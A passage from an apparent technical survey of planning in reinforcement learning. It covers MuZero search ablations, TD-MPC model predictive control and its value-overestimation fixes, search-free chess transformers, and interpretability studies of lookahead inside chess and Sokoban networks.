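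So for most of these tasks, agents need search mainly during training and can do without it afterwards. The agents without search followed their policy output, so this result doesn't show that the value estimate has replaced search. The tests may also have been easy. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular tasks don't require sophisticated reasoning, perhaps including Sokoban, even though it appears to.

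### How deep the training search has to go

A separate experiment gives better evidence about the value estimate. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with the search tree limited to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or with no limit, using the same number of simulations each time. When the search reached the limit, it stopped and used the value estimate. They then scored the agents without search to see how good a policy the agents had learned at each depth.

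Tree depth made little difference in most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees still helped in those two games, most consistently in Go, where the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96. This correlation measures how reliably the score rises with depth, not how much it rises. Deeper trees also helped in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but in Minipacman they reliably made the agent worse, with a correlation of −0.88.

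The number of simulations mattered more than the search depth. Running more simulations during training improved the policy in every task up to a point, after which performance declined in many tasks. These agents got most of the training benefit of a deep tree by comparing several actions and using the value estimate to judge each one a step or two later.

Extra search at test time did not help much either. Hamrick and colleagues raised the budgets of fully trained agents to as many as 625 simulations in the seven tasks other than Go. The median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget. With the real simulator in place of the learned model, the extra search added only about 2 points at the median. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with the simulator. Part of that gain is unfair because the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as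 when the ghosts will stop being edible. An inaccurate or incomplete model thus seems to limit search in Ms. Pacman, but in most of the other tasks extra search gained little even with a perfect model.

### Value estimates without a policy to guide them

Hamrick and colleagues also tested the same agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy output and chose the action with the highest value it found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the real simulator, when the value estimate was the only learned part that affected the choice of action.

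The clearest case is Sokoban, which has five actions, so a five-node search tries each action once and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This one-step player, which the AlphaGo Zero tournament did not include, did much worse than an agent that just followed the policy output.

Hamrick and colleagues trace the failure to actions that the policy rarely takes. The agent has little experience of the states that follow them, so its value estimates there are more likely to be badly wrong. A search that takes the maximum will often pick an action because its value is overestimated, as Q-learning did in the example with many worthless actions. MuZero's usual search avoids most of these states because the policy output steers it towards familiar actions. One step of lookahead is enough with an exact value function, but with these learned estimates it works only if something else keeps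 the search in states where the estimates are good.

Unfamiliar mazes caused a similar problem. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator raised scores more, but they levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on such mazes.

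### Policies the model has not seen

Errors can also come from the learned dynamics and rewards. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested these separately from the value estimate. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward predicted by the model with the total from the real environment.

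The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect over one or a few steps, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout), which were also the lengths used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

He and colleagues also ran the comparison on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what search can discover, because a model that scores a better policy poorly will not guide the search to it.

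To see how much this mattered for planning, they replaced the value estimate at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model. They also compared the usual search, which is guided by the policy output, with a free search that gave every action the same prior probability. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the real environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guided search improved on the policy only a little in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

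The complete MuZero agents, with their value estimates restored, played substantially better with search than without it in all three tasks. In Breakout, at least, the value estimate may explain much of that gain, although random play is also a noisy way to judge a position.

The policy output thus saves time in MuZero, as it does in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search close to the actions for which the model is accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole, where simulations guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. Guei and colleagues likewise found that the dynamics function becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning corrects for the errors and MuZero still plays well. These findings are compatible because an ordinary search averages many simulations and rarely strays far from the policy.

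He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may matter less as a simulator than as a richer way for the network to compute values and policies. That makes the Go results hard to explain, since strength kept rising in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. The learned model may simply be much better in Go than in the three tasks they studied, none of which was a board game.

### Repairs to the model

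Several later systems train the model more directly to predict what happens next. EfficientZero, described in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), penalises the difference between the hidden state that the dynamics function predicts and the one that the representation function computes from the next real observation. He and colleagues expect such losses to help when data are scarce, and they caution that their own results may not apply to systems that use them. Hamrick and colleagues tried a related change, training the model to reconstruct observations as well. Agents usually began to learn sooner, but search contributed about as much to each task as before.

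In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that MuZero's loss and others in its family, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function. More training data alone would not fix this. They propose a correction, and also find that models that represent chance have an advantage, although a deterministic model like MuZero's can be enough to predict values accurately.

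At least one line of MuZero's successors still searches at every decision despite these changes. ScaleZero, introduced in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), builds on the earlier UniZero, which runs Monte Carlo tree search inside its learned model at each time step and trains the model, policy and value estimate together. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists the computation required for these repeated searches among MuZero's main limitations, along with model errors that can bias the search over long horizons.

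## TD-MPC: controlling robots with a horizon of a few steps

AlphaZero and MuZero choose from a list of moves, but a robot's action is a set of motor commands that can each take any value within a range, so a program can't try them one by one. Engineers often use model predictive control for such machines. This is a form of receding-horizon control that compares many simulated sequences of actions over the next few steps. The controller plans again after every action, so it can correct for disturbances and errors in its model.

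A plain version of this method counts only the rewards within the horizon, which makes it short-sighted. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when a ball lands in a cup, and the ball needs twenty steps to get there. With a horizon of five steps, every sequence scores zero, so the controller cannot rank them. It will also reject a detour that takes extra effort now and brings a reward only after the horizon ends. A longer horizon helps, but it takes more computation and relies on predictions that usually get worse with each step. Engineers can instead design a reward that leads the robot in the right direction throughout, but Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, describe this as tedious and likely to leave the robot stuck. TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) present in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model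 Predictive Control*, keeps the horizon short and adds a learned value estimate at the end of each sequence.

### One decision

TD-MPC chooses each action in six steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current observation into a latent state z₀, a list of 50 numbers in most tasks.
2. The planner draws 512 random action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has its own mean and spread for every motor at every step. A learned policy proposes about 25 more sequences.
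3. A learned model rolls each sequence forward for H = 5 steps in the latent space, predicting a reward and the next latent state each time.
4. The planner scores each sequence by adding up r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H), where Q is the critic's estimate of everything that follows.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences and refits the mean and spread of the distribution to them, giving higher scores more weight. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done six rounds, or up to twelve for the hardest robots.
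6. The planner draws a sequence from the final distribution and executes only the first action. At the next moment it starts again, using the old means shifted forward by one step.

With these settings, the planner simulates about 16,000 steps to choose each action. This takes about 20 milliseconds on one graphics card, so the controller can act 50 times a second.

Between episodes, TD-MPC trains on stored experience. Like MuZero, it has no need to reconstruct what the robot observes. Its loss has three main terms, which penalise errors in the predicted reward, in the value estimate, and in the predicted next latent state compared with the encoding of the next real observation. The value target is

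r + γQ(z′, π(z′))

where z′ is the next latent state and π is the learned policy. TD-MPC therefore bootstraps in training as well as in planning. The planner would usually choose a better action than π at z′, but running it for every training target would take far too long. This shortcut later turned out to cause large errors.

### How much the estimate carries

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A planner with a horizon of three steps simulates rewards worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and the learned value function estimates the other 97.03. With five steps, the simulated part is only 4.9.

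For example, plan A might earn rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and end in a state that the critic values at 80. Plan B might earn only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 but end in a state valued at 84, perhaps because the robot has regained its balance.

| Plan | Simulated rewards | Discounted estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.97 | 0.970 × 80 = 77.62 | 80.59 |
| B | 1.18 | 0.970 × 84 = 81.51 | 82.69 |

The planner picks B, giving up immediate reward for a better position, though nothing in its three simulated steps shows why the position is better. If the true value of that position is 81.5 instead of 84, A is the better plan, so an overestimate of about 3% is enough to make the planner choose the wrong one.

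Theory can put a limit on how much such mistakes cost. Suppose the model is perfect and the estimate V is never more than ε away from the optimal value v∗. Simulating one step and taking the best action multiplies the error by γ, because the estimate enters the sum with that factor. After H − 1 such steps, the error is at most γᴴ⁻¹ε. Choosing the first action brings in one more factor of γ, so the score of every available action is within γᴴε of its true worth. In the worst case, the score of the best action is too low by that amount and the score of a poor action is too high by the same amount. The planner can then choose an action that is worse by up to 2γᴴε. It can make a similar mistake at every later step, so the total loss is at most

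2γᴴε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

This guarantee is very weak at short horizons. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. With a value estimate that is wrong by at most 1, the bound on the loss is 198 for a one-step planner and 190 for a five-step planner, so it rules out nothing in either case. The bound falls below 100 only when H reaches 69.

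Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, cite the one-step case, which Singh and Yee proved in 1994, and adapt a tighter bound from earlier work for longer plans. With a perfect model and a perfect planner, the tighter bound is 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), or about 39 for H = 5. But its derivation treats the controller as if it carried out each H-step plan in full. TD-MPC makes a new plan after every step, so the looser bound applies instead. Even a loss of 39 out of 100 would be large for an estimate that is off by 1.

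### Why short horizons can still work

The bound assumes that errors are as harmful as possible at every step. Many errors are harmless because the planner only compares plans. If the critic overestimated both final states in the example by 50, the planner would still choose B by the same margin. States that a robot can reach within three steps are similar to one another, so the critic is likely to make similar errors on all of them. The critic has to rank these nearby states correctly, which is much easier than estimating the right value everywhere.

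The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas offers another explanation, based on Newton's method for solving equations. Newton's method replaces a curve near the current guess with a straight line, solves for the line exactly, and uses the answer as its next guess. The optimal value function v∗ solves the Bellman equation, which is hard to solve because it contains a maximum over actions. One-step lookahead with an estimate V picks an action in each state. Fixing those actions removes the maximum and leaves a linear equation, whose solution is the true value of acting that way. Lookahead is therefore a Newton step from V to the value of the resulting policy. Simulating more steps moves the starting point of that Newton step closer to v∗. Newton's method converges very fast near a solution, so a policy based on lookahead can be much better than the estimate it uses.

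The earlier example with two doors and a window shows this on a small scale. The correct value of standing at the window with the answer in view is 10. If the critic's estimate is only 7, going to the window scores 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is still more than the 5 for opening a door at once, so the agent goes to the window and collects the full 9 despite the error. If the estimate is 5, going to the window scores 4.5, so the agent opens a door at random and gets 5 on average instead of 9. Newton's method is likewise unreliable when it starts far from the solution. Bertsekas's account explains why a good estimate needs little search, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether a particular network's estimate is good enough.

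Some tasks also need little foresight. In many simulated walking and running tasks, the robot earns reward at every step for its speed and posture, so a controller that plans only a few steps ahead gets useful feedback.

### Changing the horizon and removing the estimate

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC on 92 simulated control tasks. It was the first method documented to solve a set of tasks in which a simulated dog must learn to stand, walk and run. To see how much planning mattered, the researchers changed the horizon or the number of planning rounds in fully trained agents. When a four-legged robot had to walk, more planning generally improved the score, although halving the number of rounds did no harm. When the same robot had to run, cutting the horizon from five steps to one made no significant difference. The amount of planning had little effect on simpler tasks, such as balancing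 a pole on a cart. Following the learned policy without planning generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be largest for robots with many motors.

The running result shows that one simulated step can be enough after training, but it leaves open whether one step would have been enough during training, because all of these agents had learned from data that a five-step planner collected. TD-MPC lengthens the horizon from one step to five over the first 25,000 decisions, since the model is too inaccurate at the start for longer plans.

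The experiments don't include a version of TD-MPC with the terminal estimate removed. The closest comparison is a controller that planned ten steps ahead in the real simulator without a value estimate. It did well on walking and running but failed on tasks with rare rewards, even though its model was perfect and its horizon was twice as long as TD-MPC's. This fits the ball-and-cup example, but the controller also differed from TD-MPC in other ways, such as sampling 200 sequences instead of 512 and running fewer rounds.

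Jordana and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a real robot arm, which had to move back and forth between two targets separated by a thin rod. Two controllers used the same model, the same ten-step horizon (half a second) and the same starting guess for each plan. Only one added a learned value estimate at the end of the horizon. The controller without the estimate got stuck trying to pass under the rod, while the one with it lifted the arm over the rod and reached the target. At first, the controller with the estimate accumulated penalties faster because the detour required quicker movements and more torque, so a planner that counted only the next half-second would have had no basis for choosing that route.

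Jordana and colleagues also measured how much a longer horizon compensates for errors in the estimate. Their first test was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The study used no discounting and measured total cost, so lower numbers are better.

| Horizon | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.57 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 |
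| 20 steps | 4.41 |

Looking twenty times as far ahead reduced the cost by only 3.5%, so the value estimate already contained most of the information the controller needed for swinging up.

In 1,000 simulated runs of the robot arm without obstacles, longer horizons again brought the cost closer to that of a near-ideal controller. This held even when Jordana and colleagues trained the network directly on near-exact values. At least some of the remaining error therefore came from the network's limits, and planning reduced the effect of that error.

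The arm's behaviour also changed when the researchers held the rod at angles that were not in the network's training data. The controller no longer reliably found a way around the rod, because the value estimate was of little use at those angles. It still kept clear of the rod, because the planner required a minimum distance in its simulated steps. The estimate provides long-range direction, while the short simulation handles precise movement and safety.

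### TD-MPC2

The original method needed different settings for different tasks, and its training sometimes broke down. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made the method more stable and reduced the horizon to three steps. In many of the tasks an episode lasts 500 decisions, so the planner simulates less than 1% of an episode ahead. With the same settings for all 104 tasks, TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods on average in each of four task groups. The tasks included walking, handling objects, and moving a simulated hand with realistic muscles.

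Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, using recorded data from 240 earlier agents. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 16 for a network with 1 million parameters to 70.6 for one with 317 million. These results made TD-MPC2 a standard starting point for later work, but it handled only continuous actions, and extending it to discrete actions was still an open problem.

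### A critic that learns from someone else's actions

To guard against overestimation, TD-MPC2 trains five critics and computes each training target from the lower estimate from two of them chosen at random, a relative of the double Q-learning described earlier. Lin and colleagues found this was not enough. They compared the critic's prediction at the start of an episode with the discounted reward the learned policy collected, averaged over 100 episodes.

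| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 38 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking on slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the last case, the error was more than twenty times as large as the reward. The comparison used the policy without the planner, which is what the critic should have predicted, because its targets assume that the policy will choose the later actions. The error would be somewhat smaller if measured against the full agent's results, since the full agent usually does better than its policy.

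Lin and colleagues trace the problem to the shortcut in the value target. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the stored data shows what happens after those actions. The target, however, uses the value of the action that the learned policy would take next. When the two differ, the critic has to estimate the value of an action that the robot has rarely or never tried. Some of these estimates are too high, and because training favors actions with high estimates, it pushes the policy towards them. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states.

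An agent that only followed its policy would soon correct this by trying the overrated action, receiving a disappointing reward and lowering the estimate. A planner can prevent the correction by choosing a better action instead. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of six states and two endings, where the critic has the wrong values for both endings. From a starting point on the left, one simulated step is enough to lead the agent to the ending worth 10. It never visits the other ending, so the wrong estimate stays in place. When the agent later starts on the right, that estimate leads it to the worse ending.

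The training horizon affects how these errors develop. Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with horizons of one and three steps on the humanoid running task, over 2 million training steps. With one step, the error grew almost in a straight line without levelling off. With three steps, it grew faster at first and then slowed down, and the agent ended with a better score. In the 2022 experiment, a one-step horizon was enough for a four-legged robot that was already trained, but on this much harder task, training with one step worked less well than training with three.

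To reduce the mismatch, Lin and colleagues added a term to the policy's training that favours actions the planner has considered. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and doesn't alter the planner. The critic's predictions came much closer to the real rewards in all four tasks. Across 14 tasks with the 61-dimensional humanoid, the average final score more than doubled. On seven easier tasks with dogs and simpler humanoids, the improvement was small.

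One variation went further and trained the policy only to copy the planner, without using the value estimate to improve it. It performed almost as well as the main version on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. The planner still used the critic's value estimate to score the ends of its plans. The result suggests that in these tasks the estimate is useful mainly inside the planner, and that keeping the policy close to familiar actions matters more than training it to increase the estimated value. Hamrick and colleagues had found a similar weakness in MuZero, where search went wrong when it wasn't restricted to familiar actions.

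### PL-MPC and its mixed results

Several later methods also bring the policy closer to the planner. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, September 2026) argues that this fixes only one part of the system. Its method, PL-MPC, starts from TD-M(PC)² and makes three further changes.

The first change gives the critic more real evidence. The usual target contains one observed reward and an estimate of the rest, while PL-MPC's target covers three rewards before it bootstraps, using recorded rewards where it has them and the model's predictions otherwise. The second change lowers a plan's score when the critics disagree about the value of its final state, so the planner is less likely to choose plans that rely on uncertain estimates. The third change makes the policy copy the planner's actions more strongly when they come from episodes with a high total reward.

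Hansen and colleagues had already tried penalizing disagreement between critics in TD-MPC2, on an agent trained on recorded data from 80 tasks. A mild penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but a planner that avoids it too strictly also rejects good plans.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested PL-MPC on 13 humanoid tasks and four others. The table gives the average total reward and its standard deviation across training runs for five of the humanoid tasks.

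| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, hard version | 102 ± 17 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |
| Hurdles | 86 ± 26 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Walking on slopes | 210 ± 39 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Running | 196 ± 122 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Sitting, hard version | 744 ± 165 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |

TD-M(PC)² is PL-MPC without the three changes, so comparing the two shows the changes' combined effect. PL-MPC had the higher average on 11 of the 17 tasks, often by a small margin. It gained most on hurdles and the hard balancing task, where the older methods had barely made progress, but it still fell well short of the benchmark's target scores of 700 and 800. PL-MPC did worse than TD-M(PC)² on running and the hard sitting task, and on the sitting task its average was also below that of the original TD-MPC2. The size of these gains and losses is uncertain because some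 training runs went far better than others, as the large standard deviations show.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time on the hurdles and hard balancing tasks. The changes interacted differently in the two tasks, and the benefit of copying high-reward episodes depended on when in training the copying began. They then trained a controller in simulation to make a robot arm fit a wrench around a nut, and ran it on a real arm without further training. PL-MPC succeeded more often than TD-M(PC)² on the nut size used in training and on two new sizes.

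## Chess networks without search, and the lookahead found inside them

TD-MPC simulates a few steps before it relies on its value estimate. A chess program can skip the simulation and choose each move from a network's output alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built such a program in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* to see how much of a search-based engine's evaluation a network could learn.

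### Where the labels came from

The training positions came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves from about 530 million positions. Labelling them would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict the labels. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

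The program doesn't search during a game, but it learned only from labels that Stockfish had computed by searching. AlphaZero also does most of its searching before the game, in training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper by Leela's developers, describes the program's method as distilling a search-based algorithm. Memorisation can't explain the results, because chess games soon reach new positions, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles also appeared in the training data.

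When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 500 milliseconds per label instead of 50, a small network's score on 1,000 puzzles barely changed, going from 84.0% to 83.3%. At that size, the network's capacity or the amount of data seems to matter more than the depth of the search behind the labels.

### Predicting values or copying moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared networks trained to predict the value of each move, the value of each position, or the move Stockfish would play. A network that predicts position values plays by one-step lookahead, choosing the move that leads to the position with the lowest predicted value for the opponent.

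| Prediction target | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's favourite move | 0 | 0 |

Of three networks trained on the same games, the one that predicted move values played best, ahead of one that predicted position values and one that copied moves. It also had far more data, because each position supplies about 30 labelled moves but only one position value. When all three trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were equally strong. The network that copied moves was still weaker, by about 250 rating points, probably because its labels didn't include the values of the other moves.

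Hamrick and colleagues had found the opposite in MuZero, whose critic was unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. Ruoss and colleagues' networks may avoid this problem because they learned from ordinary human games, which include mistakes.

### What one step recovers

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a one-step player, which the AlphaGo Zero tournament had not included. They entered one version using AlphaZero's network and another using Leela's in a tournament with 400 games per pairing.

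| Network | Policy output only | Value output after one step | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Looking one step ahead with the value estimate added 215 Elo points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The full search added another 478 and 440 points, respectively. One step recovered 31% of the search's benefit for AlphaZero and 22% for Leela. The remaining gap is large, since a player with a 440-point lead should score about 93% against the weaker one.

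The 270-million-parameter transformer reached an Elo rating of 2,299, about level with Leela's policy output and 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. It came much closer on puzzles, solving 95.4% of 10,000, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Comparisons with the other engines are rough because, unlike the transformer, they also received the history of the game.

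Leela's developers compared their networks with DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). They used Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800 and, as DeepMind had done, tried every legal move and chose the one with the best value. Their latest networks did significantly better than the transformer, and the newest beat it even when using only the policy output. The developers took DeepMind's scores from a published chart, so the transformer may have been tested on different puzzles.

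Puzzle scores also don't reliably predict playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) further trained one of Leela's networks on puzzles alone. It improved more on tactics than any other version they trained, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 Elo points.

### A rating of 2895 and the help behind it

The 270-million-parameter transformer earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that humans often resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

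Miłosz and colleagues think calling these networks "grandmaster" level goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess, and online ratings tend to be higher than in-person ratings. The results also depend on the positions being familiar. When the pieces started in a shuffled order, the 9-million-parameter network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

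Chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is repeated. The researchers therefore added a check that gives a move a value of 50% if it would complete the third repetition. The program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into such a draw.

The other problem appears in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. Several moves can then have the same top score, and the program may switch from one winning line to another between moves. In one game it passed up a mate in three for a mate in five. Such delays give it more chances to make a mistake, and it sometimes draws or loses.

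Exact values that accounted for the repetition rule would make this indecision harmless, because any move that gave away the win would have a lower value. A discount factor below 1 would also help, because a quicker win would be worth more. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish instead. If the network and Stockfish both rated the network's top five moves above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The program that played on Lichess therefore used some search to finish won games.

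### Reading a future move inside the network

A network that chooses a move in one pass might only recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might also have learned to work out later moves in its intermediate layers. The second possibility is consistent with a result from Ruoss and colleagues. With the number of parameters held fixed, their networks with two or four layers solved at most 55% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. The extra layers could carry out successive steps of a calculation, but depth can help a network in other ways too.

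Researchers have examined the activations of chess networks, which are the numbers that a network's layers compute for a particular position. They have looked for evidence that they can decode future moves from the activations, that this information influences the network's choice of move, and that it amounts to a long plan.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. They found that the probes could detect a threat of checkmate, and inferred that the network looks at least one move ahead, because such a threat depends on a move not yet played. But a probe can't show whether the network uses this information, and the network might recognise common mating patterns without considering the move itself.

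In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for specific future moves in a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used only its policy output, with no external search. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

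The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a much smaller one found difficult. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was a clear next move to look for. A probe given the square where the first move lands identified the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

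### Testing whether it affects the choice

To test which activations influenced the large network's choice of move, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They ran the large network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those it produced on the changed board. If the network then gave the winning move a much lower probability, the replaced activations had held information it needed.

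Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the changed square. Replacing the activations on that most influential square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

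Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. In a transformer, attention weights control how much information passes from one square to another. This network has about 1.5 million of them for each position. The researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the winning move's chances of being chosen by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head to zero all at once had much less effect.

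In these puzzles, information about a future move influences the network's choice. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The experiments measured only the policy output, so they didn't test whether the value output, which uses the same 15 layers, depends on the same lookahead.

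### Seven half-moves and more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended Jenner and colleagues' work on the same network from the third move of a sequence to the fifth and seventh, counting each player's moves separately. Probes found the seventh move's landing square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low. Replacing activations on the squares of these later moves also affected the network's choice, though the size of the effect varied greatly with the pattern of moves. In some five-move sequences, replacing the activations on the fifth move's square had little effect.

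Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network chose each move about half the time. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares alternatives to some extent, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Seven half-moves include only four by the player, and they come in forced tactical sequences where most replies are easy to predict. Looking ahead this far is much less than planning a whole game. Cruz also couldn't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

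### Correct moves that the network drops

Lookahead inside the network does not always decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from each layer of the same Leela network into its final output stage to see which move it would have played at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one.

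Lookahead was still present in the puzzles that the network failed to solve. A probe could identify the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and interfering with the relevant squares still affected the winning move's probability. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, while the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

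The later layers are still essential to the network's strength. Removing the last one lowered its tournament rating from 2268 to 1670. A preference for safety is sensible in most positions but leads to mistakes in some unusual ones.

In 97% of the dropped solutions, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the policy's choice. Comparing the two moves with one step of lookahead would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the longer search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The mistakes therefore arose because the network had not learned to match its targets, rather than from errors in the targets themselves.

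More training can recover some of these moves. Miłosz and colleagues started with a newer Leela network based on the *Chessformer* design (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Monroe and colleagues report that this design added over 100 Elo points to the full Leela engine, which uses search. Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for game results, while keeping it close to its original policy. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

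In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. The training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Although this training used no search, it relied on earlier search because the original network had learned to imitate search results.

### Plans in Sokoban agents trained without a model

Sokoban provides stronger evidence of longer plans. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained agents on the game without giving them a search procedure or a model of the rules. An agent gained 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step. Its network was recurrent, so it carried an internal state from one step to the next.

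*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that giving one of these networks extra time to compute, by feeding it the first screen ten times before it moved, improved its solve rate by 4.7%. This would be expected if the network plans, but the extra passes might improve its choice of moves in some other way.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the internal state of a model-free agent. They chose concepts that would be useful for planning, used probes to check whether the network represented them, and found plans for pushing boxes to targets. When they altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, so the plans influence its actions. The network forms these plans through a process that resembles a search working from both ends of a route at once and following several routes in parallel.

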